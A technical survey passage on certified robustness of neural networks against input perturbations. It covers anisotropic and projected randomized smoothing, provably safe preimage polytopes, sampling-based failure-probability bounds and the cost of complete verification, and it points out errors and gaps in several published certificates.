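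Uniform noise gives a similar certificate in the shape of a stretched cross-polytope, which is a rhombus in two dimensions. It contains every perturbation for which the sum of |δⱼ|/λⱼ is at most p_A − p_B, where λⱼ is the half-width of the noise along axis j. On ImageNet, ANCER's average radius in the matching ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute changes, was 0.730, compared with 0.729 for noise of equal width along every axis. The average proxy radius was 1.513, so nearly all of the gain here was in volume.

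### Neighbouring inputs, different classifiers

The Lipschitz proof compares the smoothed predictions at x and x + δ under the same noise distribution. If a program chooses the distribution separately for each input, it may choose a different one at x + δ, and the certificate at x then doesn't cover its prediction there.

Suppose a program chooses noise scales of 0.25 and 1 at (0, 4.1), just outside the rhombus. The smoothed classifier predicts B with probability 0.78, and the certified ellipse extends 0.76 along x₂, so it includes (0, 3.9). If the program chooses scales of 0.005 and 0.02 at (0, 3.9), more than 99.9 per cent of the noisy copies fall inside the rhombus and the prediction is A. The label changes inside the certified ellipse, although each calculation is correct for the classifier smoothed with the noise scales used at that point.

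The optimisation can make this worse because it favours noise that widens the leading class's margin, whichever class that is. It can therefore also enlarge the region around a manipulated image that has been given the wrong label. On ImageNet, ANCER certified 70 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, the same share that it classified correctly without any perturbation. Without a further safeguard, these certificates describe how stable each prediction would be if the noise stayed fixed, but the program changes the noise with the input.

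As a safeguard, ANCER stores every input it has certified, along with the prediction and the ellipsoid. It compares each new input with stored inputs that have a different label. If the new input lies in one of their ellipsoids, ANCER abstains. If the new input lies outside them but its ellipsoid overlaps one of them, ANCER replaces the new ellipsoid with a ball small enough to avoid the stored one.

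To test for overlap, ANCER first checks whether balls drawn around the two ellipsoids intersect, which takes little time. If they do, it uses an exact test. Two axis-aligned ellipsoids with centres a and b and semi-axes αⱼ and βⱼ are disjoint if, for some t between 0 and 1,

Σ (bⱼ − aⱼ)² / (αⱼ²/t + βⱼ²/(1 − t)) > 1.

This is a convex problem in the single variable t, so a solver can settle it quickly. (The printed formula for the replacement ball is wrong, because it uses entries of the inverse shape matrix in place of semi-axes. For a round region of radius 0.5, it could allow a ball of radius 4.)

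Once ANCER has stored an ellipsoid, a later input inside it cannot receive a different label, though it may receive no label. Every prediction requires comparisons that take time proportional to the number of stored inputs. Eiras and colleagues suggest using search trees to reduce this time and clearing the memory whenever the model changes. They recommend the method for offline use, where speed matters less.

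In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) object that ANCER's memory makes its predictions depend on the order of the inputs. The classifier also changes after every input, so it is unclear which classifier the certificate describes. An attacker could exploit the order by submitting a manipulated image before the clean one. ANCER will then abstain on the clean image if it lies in the region stored for the manipulated image.

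A more basic problem is that the guarantee comes from the memory, while the smoothing calculation only sets the size of each region. ANCER abstains whenever its prediction would contradict a stored region, so the memory would enforce a region of any size, however it was chosen.

Eiras and colleagues found few overlaps in their experiments, and no test image fell inside a region with a different label. Their reported results count every overlap as an abstention, so the order of the images had almost no effect on them. But test images are usually far from one another, whereas an attacker would submit inputs close to a certified one. The low number of overlaps therefore doesn't show how often ANCER would abstain under attack.

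### Rotated ellipsoids

ANCER's ellipsoids, like the boxes of Liu and colleagues, are axis-aligned. Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, in *RANCER*, remove this restriction by using the covariance matrix

A = U D Uᵀ,

where D is diagonal and the columns of U are the ellipsoid's axes. Optimising U for every image would take too much computation, so they compute the Hessian of the loss at the image, which is the matrix of second derivatives, and use its eigenvectors as the axes. The program then only has to optimise the n scales in D, much as ANCER does. (The certificate printed in the paper contains D⁻¹ where it should contain A⁻¹, which would leave the ellipsoid unrotated.)

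The Hessian is a reasonable guide because its eigenvectors separate directions in which the loss curves sharply from those in which it is nearly flat. When Rumezhak and colleagues used its eigenvalues as the noise scales, or as starting values for the optimisation, too much noise was added and the results got worse.

On CIFAR-10, rotation raised certified accuracy from 75 to 81 per cent at a radius of 0.25 and from 43 to 48 per cent at 0.5. The average proxy radius rose from 0.72 to 0.80. These gains are meaningful only within this experiment, because its baseline figures for ANCER are far below the 85 and 77 per cent that Eiras and colleagues reported at the same radii.

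RANCER took 19.1 seconds per image, compared with 7.65 for ANCER on the same graphics card. RANCER also keeps the memory, which must now store a matrix U for every image. Each matrix takes about 38 megabytes in single precision, so the CIFAR-10 test set would need about 380 gigabytes. The overlap test is also slower because it uses full matrices.

### A network that generates the noise

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, Hong and Hong (2022) replace the optimisation with a small convolutional network that takes the image and outputs a noise mean and a noise scale for every pixel. They train this generator together with the classifier, using an objective that rewards correct predictions on noisy images, keeps the means small, and holds the smallest scale near a target value. The running time with the generator was 27.4 seconds per ImageNet image, compared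 with 27.1 for fixed round noise.

The certificate is the ball of radius r · min σⱼ, so it leaves out the parts of the ellipsoid that extend beyond that ball. On CIFAR-10, this ball certified 68 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 43 per cent for fixed noise, and 45 per cent at a radius of 1.5, compared with 14 per cent. On ImageNet at a radius of 2.5, it certified 34 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for fixed noise.

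However, the theorem behind the certificate assumes a fixed mean and covariance, while the generator produces new ones for every input. Hong and Hong apply the theorem to each input separately, without a memory or a bound on how much the generator's output can change.

This gap is especially serious because Hong and Hong intend the noise means to move an input towards the centre of its class. If a generator did this perfectly, each image would land on a typical example of the class it resembles most. The classifier would then be almost certain about every image, and every image would receive a large certified radius. But two nearly identical images on either side of a class boundary would land on different examples and receive different labels. Each would lie inside the other's certified ball, so at least one of the certificates would be false. The reported accuracies are therefore not proven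 accuracies of the deployed system.

Hong and Hong also attacked images before certifying them. With a noise scale of 1, the attack reduced accuracy at radius 0 from 57 to 40 per cent with the generator and from 44 to 30 per cent with fixed noise. This experiment can't confirm the certificates either, because it allowed changes of 16/255 per pixel value. Those changes can add up to an ℓ₂ distance of about 24 on ImageNet, while the largest radius in the comparison was 3.5.

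### A region without limits in some directions

Projected smoothing avoids the problem by using the same noise for every input. Pfrommer and colleagues first find the k directions in which the training images vary most. These principal components form the columns of a matrix U. The classifier computes Uᵀx, adds round noise to these k numbers, turns the result back into an image and passes it to the network. If ordinary smoothing certifies a radius R in the k-dimensional space, the label is stable for every perturbation with

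‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ R.

A perturbation in the discarded directions has Uᵀδ = 0, so it can be arbitrarily large. The region is a cylinder, the limit of an ellipsoid whose semi-axes in the discarded directions grow without bound.

Discarding x₂ in the example changes the margin to 1 − |x₁| and the safe set to a vertical strip. The new classifier predicts A at (0, 10), where the original network predicts B. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether x₂ contains information about the true label. For images, the discarded directions contain little of this information. Keeping 450 of 3,072 directions on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy from 87.8 to 85.8 per cent.

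Unprotected networks are still sensitive to these directions. Pfrommer and colleagues restricted PGD attacks to the components with the least variance. These attacks succeeded about as often as unrestricted ones when allowed roughly four times as much change per pixel. Projected smoothing is immune to such attacks if it discards all the components they use.

The cylinder has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues measure only the part inside the cube of valid images, in which every pixel value lies between −½ and ½. They bound this volume from below by cutting the cylinder into slices parallel to the discarded directions. Vaaler proved in 1979 that every flat slice through the centre of a unit cube has a volume of at least 1, measured in the slice's own dimension. A slice may miss the centre, but if it contains a point whose coordinates are all at most t in absolute value, its volume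 is still at least (1 − 2t)^(n−k). Let t be the smallest such value for the slice through x. Moving the slice by up to r increases this value by at most r. Multiplying the smallest slice by the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius r gives

volume ≥ π^(k/2) / Γ(k/2 + 1) · r^k · (1 − 2r − 2t)^(n−k)

for any r up to R, as long as r + t is at most ½. Computing t requires a linear program, which took about 16 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and was too large for the available memory on ImageNet. Checking whether one particular perturbation lies in the region takes only a matrix multiplication.

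The median volume of the certified regions on CIFAR-10 was at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, compared with 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ for ANCER and 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for ordinary smoothing. Pfrommer and colleagues ran ANCER without its memory, so its volumes are upper limits. The difference of 706 orders of magnitude from ANCER corresponds to a proxy radius only 1.7 times as large. On SVHN the difference was 2,453 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 6.3 in the proxy radius.

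The bound also barely depends on how robust the classifier is in the directions it keeps. A larger r enlarges the ball but shrinks the slices, so the bound is highest at r = k(1 − 2t)/(2n), or at R if that is smaller. With k = 450 and n = 3,072, this optimum can't exceed 0.073. The reported median corresponds to t ≈ 0.40 and an optimal r of about 0.014, so any certified radius above 0.014 would give the same bound for such an image. The actual radii in the kept directions were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, whose median volume corresponds to a radius of 0.5, so protection against attacks within those directions is about the same as before.

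### Combining overlapping certificates

Fixed noise also makes it possible to join the certified regions of different inputs, since all of them belong to the same smoothed classifier. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022), in *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, use this to enlarge the certified radius at an input x₁. They look for a neighbour x₂ whose certified ball is so large that it contains the ball around x₁. The radius at x₁ can then increase to

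r₂ − ‖x₂ − x₁‖,

where r₂ is the radius of the ball around x₂. A gradient search looks for the neighbour that makes this value largest.

But the Lipschitz property behind the certificate rules out any gain from a single neighbour. With exact probabilities, moving a distance d can increase the certified radius by at most d. So r₂ is at most r₁ + ‖x₂ − x₁‖, and the new radius can't exceed the old one, r₁. If the search finds a larger value, the cause must be sampling error, which the search tends to select for because it tries many neighbours and keeps the best result. To preserve the stated confidence level, it would have to divide the permitted failure probability among all the neighbours it tries.

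Two neighbours on opposite sides of x₁ can increase the radius there. Suppose the radius at x₁ is 0.5 and two neighbours, each 0.1 away in opposite directions, have radii of 0.55. Neither of their balls contains the ball around x₁, but their union contains a ball around x₁ of radius √(0.55² − 0.1²), or about 0.541. Adding more balls soon becomes impractical. The surfaces of the two balls meet in a sphere of one dimension less, and increasing the radius further would require covering that whole sphere with more balls. The number needed grows exponentially with n.

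The limits on pixel values can also increase the certified radius. If the closest point to x₁ outside a neighbour's ball is not a valid image, an attacker can't use it, so the radius at x₁ can extend to the closest valid point outside that ball.

Cullen and colleagues report larger radii for more than 80 per cent of images from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet, and an average increase of about 5 per cent. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. Since one of their three methods can't improve an exact radius, part of the reported increase may be sampling error.

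The same construction would work for ellipsoids if every input used the same Σ, because rescaling the coordinates would turn all the ellipsoids into balls. ANCER's ellipsoids come from different classifiers, so their union isn't a certified region for any one of those classifiers.

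## What share of a neighbourhood can be proved safe?

All the certificates so far cover regions in which no input changes the label. If a neighbourhood contains a single unsafe input, none of them can certify it, even if almost all of it is safe. Some methods instead prove a lower bound on the share of the neighbourhood that keeps its label by collecting inputs that are provably safe, and others estimate this share from random samples. The share is the right measure of robustness to random noise, but even a very high share may offer little protection against an attacker.

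The example network g(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|/4 isn't robust on the square where |x₁| and |x₂| are at most 1, because g(1, 1) = −0.25. The unsafe inputs form four triangles, one at each corner, with sides of 1 and 1/4 along the edges of the square. The triangles have a total area of 0.5 and the square has an area of 4, so 87.5 per cent of the square is safe.

The box with |x₁| ≤ 3/4 and |x₂| ≤ 1 lies inside the safe set and touches its boundary only at the corners. The box fills 75 per cent of the square, so a method that finds it proves that at least 75 per cent of the square is safe. The method leaves the other 25 per cent undecided, although half of that is also safe.

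### A polytope from linear bounds

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. If the outputs are those in which class i scores highest, the preimage within a neighbourhood is the neighbourhood's safe part. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, construct an inner region of the preimage from the same linear bounds that α-CROWN computes. For each wrong class k, bound propagation gives a linear function that never exceeds the margin in the neighbourhood:

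aₖᵀx + bₖ ≤ fᵢ(x) − fₖ(x).

If the left-hand side is negative somewhere, the proof of robustness fails, but the margin is still non-negative wherever aₖᵀx + bₖ ≥ 0. The inputs that satisfy this inequality for every wrong class form a polytope inside the safe set. Unlike the boxes and ellipsoids that volume maximisation produces, this polytope doesn't have to contain the original input.

On the square, the upper line for each ReLU in the example is (z + 1)/2. The terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel, so the bound is the constant 1 − 1 − 1/4 = −1/4 and the polytope is empty. Cutting the square along x₁ = 0 gives a better bound. In the right half, ReLU(x₁) equals x₁ and ReLU(−x₁) is zero, so the bound becomes 3/4 − x₁. The left half is symmetric, and the two polytopes together form the box that fills 75 per cent of the square. Cutting each half along x₂ = 0 makes every bound exact, and the four resulting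 polytopes cover the full 87.5 per cent.

### Choosing the slopes for volume

When a ReLU is bounded below by a line, the slope α that gives the best worst-case bound can be the worst for approximating a preimage. Suppose the margin is ReLU(z) − 1/4 for a single input z between −1 and 1. The linear lower bound is αz − 1/4, whose lowest value is −α − 1/4. α-CROWN maximises that value by setting α to 0, but the bound is then negative everywhere, so the polytope is empty. With α = 1, the polytope contains every z from 1/4 to 1, which is the whole safe set.

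Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the slopes that maximise the polytope's volume. Exact volumes take too long to compute, so their program draws N random points from the region C and counts how many lie in the polytope. This count changes in jumps, which gradient ascent can't handle. The program replaces each jump with the sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a smooth step from 0 to 1, and also smooths the minimum over the wrong classes:

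volume ≈ (vol(C)/N) · Σⱼ σ( −log Σₖ exp(−aₖᵀxⱼ − bₖ) ).

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the polytope remains safe even if errors in this estimate make it smaller than necessary.

### Where to cut

The program keeps a queue of subregions. It repeatedly takes the one with the largest estimated gap between its safe part and its polytope, cuts it in two, and computes a new polytope for each half. The user can stop the program at any time and keep the polytopes found so far.

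The program tries a cut along every feature and keeps the best one, because the choice greatly affects the result. If it cuts the square along x₂ = 0 first, the bound is −|x₂|/4 and the polytopes have no area, compared with 75 per cent for a cut along x₁ = 0. At the start, every cut may leave the polytopes empty, and the number of sampled points inside them is then zero for every feature and can't be used to rank the cuts. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the method, instead ranks them by the smoothed estimate, which also rises when a polytope's sides move closer to the sampled points. This halved the average computing time.

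Trying every feature takes too much memory when the input is a 784-pixel image, so for images PREMAP cuts a region according to whether an unstable hidden unit is on or off. It picks the unit that divides the sampled points most evenly. Each cut fixes the state of only one unit. In the example, fixing the state of ReLU(x₁) leaves the line for ReLU(−x₁) unchanged, and the two polytopes cover only 50 per cent of the square. On a pole-balancing task, PREMAP needed 106 polytopes when it cut by units and 3 when it cut by features. To make each cut more effective, PREMAP also adds a multiple of the unit's preactivation, whose sign the cut fixes, to the linear bound and optimises that multiple together with the slopes.

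### Which steps are proofs

When the program cuts along input features, the linear bounds prove every polytope safe, no matter how the program chose the cuts and slopes. The same is true of cuts on first-layer units, which switch on or off at a hyperplane.

Units in deeper layers switch on and off at a bent surface. According to Zhang and colleagues, any linear function between the lower and upper bounds on the unit's preactivation can separate the two polytopes. The polytopes then stay disjoint, but some inputs on the "off" side may turn the unit on, even though the bound for that side assumes it is off.

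For example, suppose x lies between −1 and 1, a second-layer unit has the preactivation |x| − 1/4, and the margin is 1 − 2ReLU(|x| − 1/4). The constant −1/4 is a valid lower bound on the preactivation. Because this bound is negative, the whole interval counts as the off side, where the bound on the margin is 1. But the margin at x = 1 is −0.5. The program could avoid this error by requiring the unit's upper bound to be at most zero on the off side, though the polytopes would then cover less. The PREMAP results for MNIST use cuts on hidden units, so whether those polytopes are safe depends on how the software implements this step.

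All the volumes are estimated from samples. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for proving that at least a share p of a region is safe stops when the estimated volume of the polytopes reaches p, although they call the algorithm sound and their guarantees exact. In tests on three control tasks with p = 90 per cent, the estimates were 90.8 per cent for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, after 5.6 seconds, and 90.0 per cent for both pole balancing and a lunar landing, after 12 and 429 seconds respectively. If the last two estimates were slightly too high, the true shares would be below 90 per cent. For networks with only a few inputs, specialised software could compute the volumes exactly and complete the proof.

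Otherwise, the share is a statistical claim. Suppose that 75 per cent of 10,000 random points in the square fall in the polytopes. Hoeffding's inequality then gives 99.9 per cent confidence that the polytopes fill at least 73.1 per cent of the square. Running the network on the same points would show that about 87.5 per cent of them are safe, which gives the same confidence that at least 85.6 per cent of the square is safe. Someone who wants only the share, and accepts a confidence level, therefore doesn't need the polytopes. But the polytopes also describe which inputs are safe, and later proofs can use that description.

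### Coverage and run times

Zhang and colleagues report coverage, the volume of the polytopes divided by the volume of the safe part of the neighbourhood. In the example, the box that fills 75 per cent of the neighbourhood has a coverage of 75/87.5, or 86 per cent. The polytopes' share of the whole neighbourhood is never higher than their coverage, and is lower if the neighbourhood contains many unsafe inputs. The program stops when coverage reaches a target, which was 90 per cent for the first two tasks in the table and 75 per cent for the others.

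| Task | Inputs | Hidden layers | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 | 1 of 20 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 4 | 1 of 21 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 2 of 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Landing on the moon | 8 | 2 of 64 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Flying in formation | 8 | 2 of 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| MNIST, all pixels, up to 0.08 | 784 | 6 of 100 | 290 | 75.1% | 218 s |
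| MNIST, all pixels, up to 0.09 | 784 | 6 of 100 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| MNIST, any change to an 8 × 7 corner patch | 784 | 6 of 100 | 954 | 21.4% | 677 s |

Accepting an incomplete preimage saves a lot of time, since an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret took 3,175 and 6,363 seconds on the first two tasks. On MNIST, the difficulty depends less on the number of pixels than on how many units are unstable. The approximate method covered the entire neighbourhood with two polytopes when each pixel could change by up to 0.06, but needed 563 to cover three quarters of the safe part at 0.09. Without the optimised multiples of the preactivations, its coverage at 0.09 was only 16.5 per cent. The corner patch has just 56 free pixels, but they can take any value, which makes many more units unstable.

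PREMAP also reached an estimated coverage of 100 per cent for an MNIST neighbourhood of radius 0.04 in three seconds, whereas α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier built on α-CROWN, had failed to settle the same case within its time limit. The estimate means that every sampled point fell inside one of the two polytopes. An adversarial example could still lie in a gap too small for the samples to reveal, so the result doesn't prove the prediction robust.

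### Estimating the failure probability from samples

If polytopes aren't needed, a program can simply draw random inputs and run the network on them. Webb and colleagues estimated failure probabilities by sampling in 2018, but without a formal guarantee. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, add one. Their program draws N noisy copies of an input and computes the margin of the true class over one chosen wrong class for each copy. If the lowest of these margins isn't negative and

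N ≥ (2/ε)(log(1/δ) + 1),

then the probability of that misclassification is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this takes about 25,000 copies, regardless of the number of pixels or the size of the network.

Such a rule works because, if the network fails with a probability above ε, the chance that it succeeds on all N independent copies is less than (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). This last bound falls to δ when N is log(1/δ)/ε, or about 11,500 in the same case, so the published rule requires roughly twice as many copies as necessary.

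The method assumes nothing about the network, and the noise can have any distribution. But the copies must be independent and come from the noise that the system will meet in use. The confidence level accounts only for sampling error. If a network fails more often than ε, the method would still certify it in at most a share δ of runs. Unlike a randomized smoothing certificate, the result applies to the original network and covers only random noise.

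Anderson and Sojoudi use the test to find the largest radius at which uniform noise causes failures with probability at most ε. On MNIST networks with ReLU units, their radii were 7 to 44 times as large as those of PROVEN, a method by Weng and colleagues that first bounds the margin by linear functions and then bounds the probability. PROVEN's probability bound doesn't rely on samples, so it carries no risk δ, but its linear bounds are so loose that its radii stayed close to the worst-case ones. Two details weaken the comparison. The experiment picked one wrong class at random for each image, so the radii don't rule out confusion with the others. Testing the margin over all the wrong classes at once would fix this without extra samples. The search also repeats the test at many radii, which increases the risk of a false certificate. After 20 tests, the risk can be as high as 20δ, which is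 still only 0.0002 when δ = 10⁻⁵.

A less strict test, from Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, allows some copies to fail. They call a network ε-robust at an input if less than a share ε of a given ball around it is misclassified. Deciding this exactly is PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP problem, so they use a hypothesis test. It accepts the network if the share of correctly classified samples exceeds a threshold set slightly above 1 − ε, to limit the probability of accepting a network that isn't ε-robust.

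However, the printed threshold is wrong because it makes the excess proportional to the variance of a single sample, ε(1 − ε), instead of the standard deviation, √(ε(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.001, the excess is about 32 times too small, so a test designed to accept a borderline network 1 per cent of the time would accept it about 47 per cent of the time. The corrected formula still relies on a normal approximation, which is accurate only when the sample contains enough failures.

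### How many inputs lie near the decision boundary?

Sampling can also show how many inputs are nearly unsafe, but only for one network at a time. A theorem about tubular neighbourhoods bounds that number for every network of a given size. The robustness radius of an input is its distance to the decision boundary, so the inputs with a radius below ε form a layer within ε of the boundary on either side. This layer is the boundary's tubular neighbourhood. The probability that an input drawn uniformly from a ball has a robustness radius below ε is the layer's share of the ball's volume.

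*Tubular Neighbourhoods of Pfaffian Sets and Applications to Neural Networks* (Lezeau and Lotz, 2026) bounds the share of a neighbourhood that can be proved safe for networks with Pfaffian activation functions. A function is Pfaffian if it is a polynomial in its inputs and functions q₁, …, qₛ, where every partial derivative of each qᵢ is a polynomial in the inputs and q₁, …, qᵢ. The sigmoid σ is Pfaffian because its derivative is σ(1 − σ). Tanh is also Pfaffian, but ReLU isn't, because it has a corner at zero.

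Their proof reduces the volume to counting. A thin layer around a surface has a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area, and the area within a ball is limited if no line crosses the surface too often. Curvature adds terms that depend on how many points of the surface, or of a flat slice through it, face in a given direction. Each count is the number of solutions of a system of equations, which a theorem by Khovanskii bounds for Pfaffian functions. For n inputs, ℓ hidden layers, h sigmoid or tanh units in total, and a ball of radius ρ, the result for the boundary between two classes is

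P(distance ≤ ε) ≤ (2^(h(h−1)/2) · Bʰ/ℓ) · [(1 + (2ℓ + 1)ε/ρ)ⁿ − (1 + ε/ρ)ⁿ],

where B = 1 + (n − 1)(2ℓ − 1) + 2ℓ · min(n, h). The theorem assumes that the gradient of the margin is never zero on the boundary. With m classes, the bound is multiplied by the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2.

For small ε, the bound is proportional to ε/ρ, which is the best possible rate for a surface, but the constant is enormous. For a single sigmoid unit with two inputs, whose boundary is a straight line through the centre of the ball, the true probability at ε = 0.01ρ is 1.3 per cent and the bound is 16 per cent. For an MNIST classifier with one layer of 100 units, the bound falls below 1 only if ε is less than about 10⁻¹⁷⁹⁴ · ρ, so the bound is useless in practice.

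For a single layer of w sigmoid units with rational weights, Lezeau and Lotz replace the exponential growth with a bound of the form H · wⁿ · ε/ρ. H depends on n and on L, the largest first-layer weight after all the weights are scaled up to whole numbers. With two inputs, ten units and L = 1, the sharpest version of the bound falls below 1 when ε is about ρ/8,000. Writing weights between −1 and 1 to three decimal places can raise L to 1,000, even though the extra decimals barely change the network. The bound is then below 1 only if ε is less than a billionth of ρ. For 784 inputs and 100 units, wⁿ alone is 10¹⁵⁶⁸.

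The theorem is therefore more informative about growth than about any particular network. For a fixed input dimension n, the share of fragile inputs in a single-layer network grows at most polynomially with the width w. Lezeau and Lotz show that the exponent n is optimal for one of the counts in the proof, but it is still unknown whether the share itself can grow as fast as wⁿ. They conjecture that the count also grows polynomially with width in deeper networks.

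### Why 99.99 per cent may not stop an attacker

If 0.01 per cent of a neighbourhood is unsafe, a random perturbation lands in the unsafe part once in 10,000 tries on average, but an attacker doesn't pick perturbations at random. Whether a PGD attack succeeds depends on where the unsafe inputs are and whether the network's gradients lead to them, and hardly at all on how much of the neighbourhood they fill. A small unsafe share can also contain many inputs. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit can go up or down by at most 8 grey levels, the neighbourhood contains about 10⁹⁶⁵ images, and 0.01 per cent of them is more than 10⁹⁶⁰ images.

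The difference between random and chosen perturbations grows with the number of inputs. In the two-dimensional example, the largest safe square has a half-width of 0.8, and a square that is 99.99 per cent safe has a half-width of 0.805. For a linear margin to which 784 pixels contribute equally, the worst perturbation moves every pixel in the harmful direction, so the effects add up, while the effects of uniform random noise mostly cancel. A box 13 times as wide as the largest safe one is therefore about 99.99 per cent safe, even though an attacker can change the classification by moving each pixel only a thirteenth as far as the box allows.

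Testing more random samples wouldn't reveal the risk of an attack. In a box four times as wide as the largest safe one, fewer than one random input in 40 billion is unsafe, but an attacker can reach an unsafe input with a quarter of the permitted change, so a certificate used for security has to cover the whole neighbourhood.

### Where a share is the right quantity

The share is the right quantity when nobody chooses the perturbation, as with electronic noise in a sensor. A certificate that allows no failures can be too strict to be useful in such cases. Huang and colleagues cite a result that, for a well-trained ResNet on ImageNet, more than 90 per cent of neighbourhoods of radius 2/255 contain an unsafe input. A worst-case verifier can only show that these predictions aren't robust, whereas a failure probability distinguishes a network that fails once in a million times from one that fails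 once in ten. Safety requirements for machines are also often stated as failure rates.

A share measured by volume assumes uniform noise. Huang and colleagues mention raindrops on a camera and changes in lighting, which alter many pixels together and so don't resemble points drawn uniformly from a ball. A sampling test can use recorded or simulated rain. The confidence ellipsoids described earlier need only the mean and covariance of the noise, though they give a weaker guarantee. With PREMAP's polytopes, one would have to add up the probability that the noise falls in each polytope rather than the polytopes' volumes.

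The acceptable share also depends on how often the system makes a decision. A controller that acts ten times a second, with independent noise and a 0.01 per cent chance of failure each time, fails about once every 17 minutes. This may be tolerable if the next decision corrects the error, but not if a single wrong command can cause a crash.

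## How do these certificates compare with other verification methods?

Complete verifiers divide a problem into cases until they have settled all of them, so they are slow and may not finish. Users often have to choose between them and a faster method that may fail. The choice also depends on the perturbations users expect and how much they trust the software that computes the proof.

### Why exact verification is hard

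A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is much harder. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) notes that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary task, and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) accordingly describes computing exact robustness as coNP-hard.

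*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that shows where the difficulty of verification comes from. The networks in these problems encode logical formulas. Each formula has v variables and c clauses, and each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "a is true, b is false, or d is true". Each network has v inputs between 0 and 1 and a single hidden layer of c + 2v units.

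One construction of this size represents the clause above with the unit ReLU(b − a − d). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. For each variable x, two more units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input can make all these quantities zero only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A complete verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve every such formula quickly.

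Other networks are easy to verify. The example network g(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|/4 is the smallest of four affine functions, so finding its exact minimum over an ellipsoid takes four short calculations. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023) show in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* that every ReLU network can be written as a minimum of maxima of affine functions. Once a network is in this form, convex optimisation can find its exact lowest margin over a bounded convex set, under some technical conditions. This takes time polynomial in the size of the min-max form, which can be far larger than the network. A program that could always convert networks to this form quickly could also solve the logical formulas quickly.

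### Mixed-integer programs and branch-and-bound

The mixed-integer program in LEVIS gives each ReLU unit a 0–1 variable a and uses one large constant M for all units. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that a version with individual bounds l and u on the preactivation z is exact:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow every point in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the tightest convex description of a single unit. If a is fractional in the solution, the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately. Tighter bounds on the preactivation make the triangle smaller. With bounds of −0.5 and 0.5, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.25 at z = 0. With bounds of −10 and 10, it allows up to 5, and the solver has to try many more cases.

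Branch-and-bound verifiers for neural networks replace the general solver with bound propagation, which runs quickly on a graphics card. In the usual loop, as Li and colleagues describe it, the verifier computes a linear lower bound wᵀx + b on the margin. If its minimum is positive, the case is verified. Otherwise the verifier runs the network on the input where the bound is lowest. For a box, that input is the corner with each coordinate at its lower limit where w is positive and at its upper limit where w is negative. For an ellipsoid with centre q and shape matrix Q, it is q − Qw/√(wᵀQw). If the network changes its label there, that input is a counterexample. If not, the verifier splits the case in two according to whether some unstable unit is on or off, and repeats.

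On the disc of radius 0.9, α-CROWN's bound for g is −0.125, although the true lowest margin is 0.072. Cutting the disc along x₁ = 0 gives the bound 0.775 − x₁ on the right half. Its lowest value is still −0.125, at (0.9, 0), where the network's margin is 0.1. Cutting this half along x₂ = 0 makes the bound exact, and both quarters have a lowest margin of 0.072. The left half works the same way, so the α-CROWN proof needs four cases, whereas the SDP-CROWN proof needs one.

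N unstable units can produce up to 2ᴺ cases, or about a trillion for 40 units. In practice, one bound often settles a case in which many units are still unstable, so the choice of which unit to split next greatly affects the running time. Li and colleagues give an example with two units of equal weight, one with preactivations from −2 to 18 and the other from −4 to 4. The first has the wider interval, but at the input that blocks the proof its preactivation is 8, where the upper line exceeds the ReLU by only 1. The second unit's preactivation there is 0, where its upper line exceeds the ReLU by 2. Splitting the second unit therefore removes twice as much error at that input. Li and colleagues choose units by this error, weighted by its effect on the margin, and report smaller search trees.

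### What completeness costs

Even networks trained to be easy to certify can take a very long time to verify. Ladner and colleagues report an experiment in which α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems on six such networks. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and these alone took almost 35 days of computing.

Timeouts can also make it unclear which network is more robust. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255, the verifier certified 66.04 per cent of the images for a seven-layer convolutional network and 60.28 per cent for a wider version. But it timed out on 6.58 per cent for the first and 14.33 per cent for the second. The true share of stable, correct predictions could therefore be as high as 72.62 per cent for the narrower network and 74.61 per cent for the wider one.

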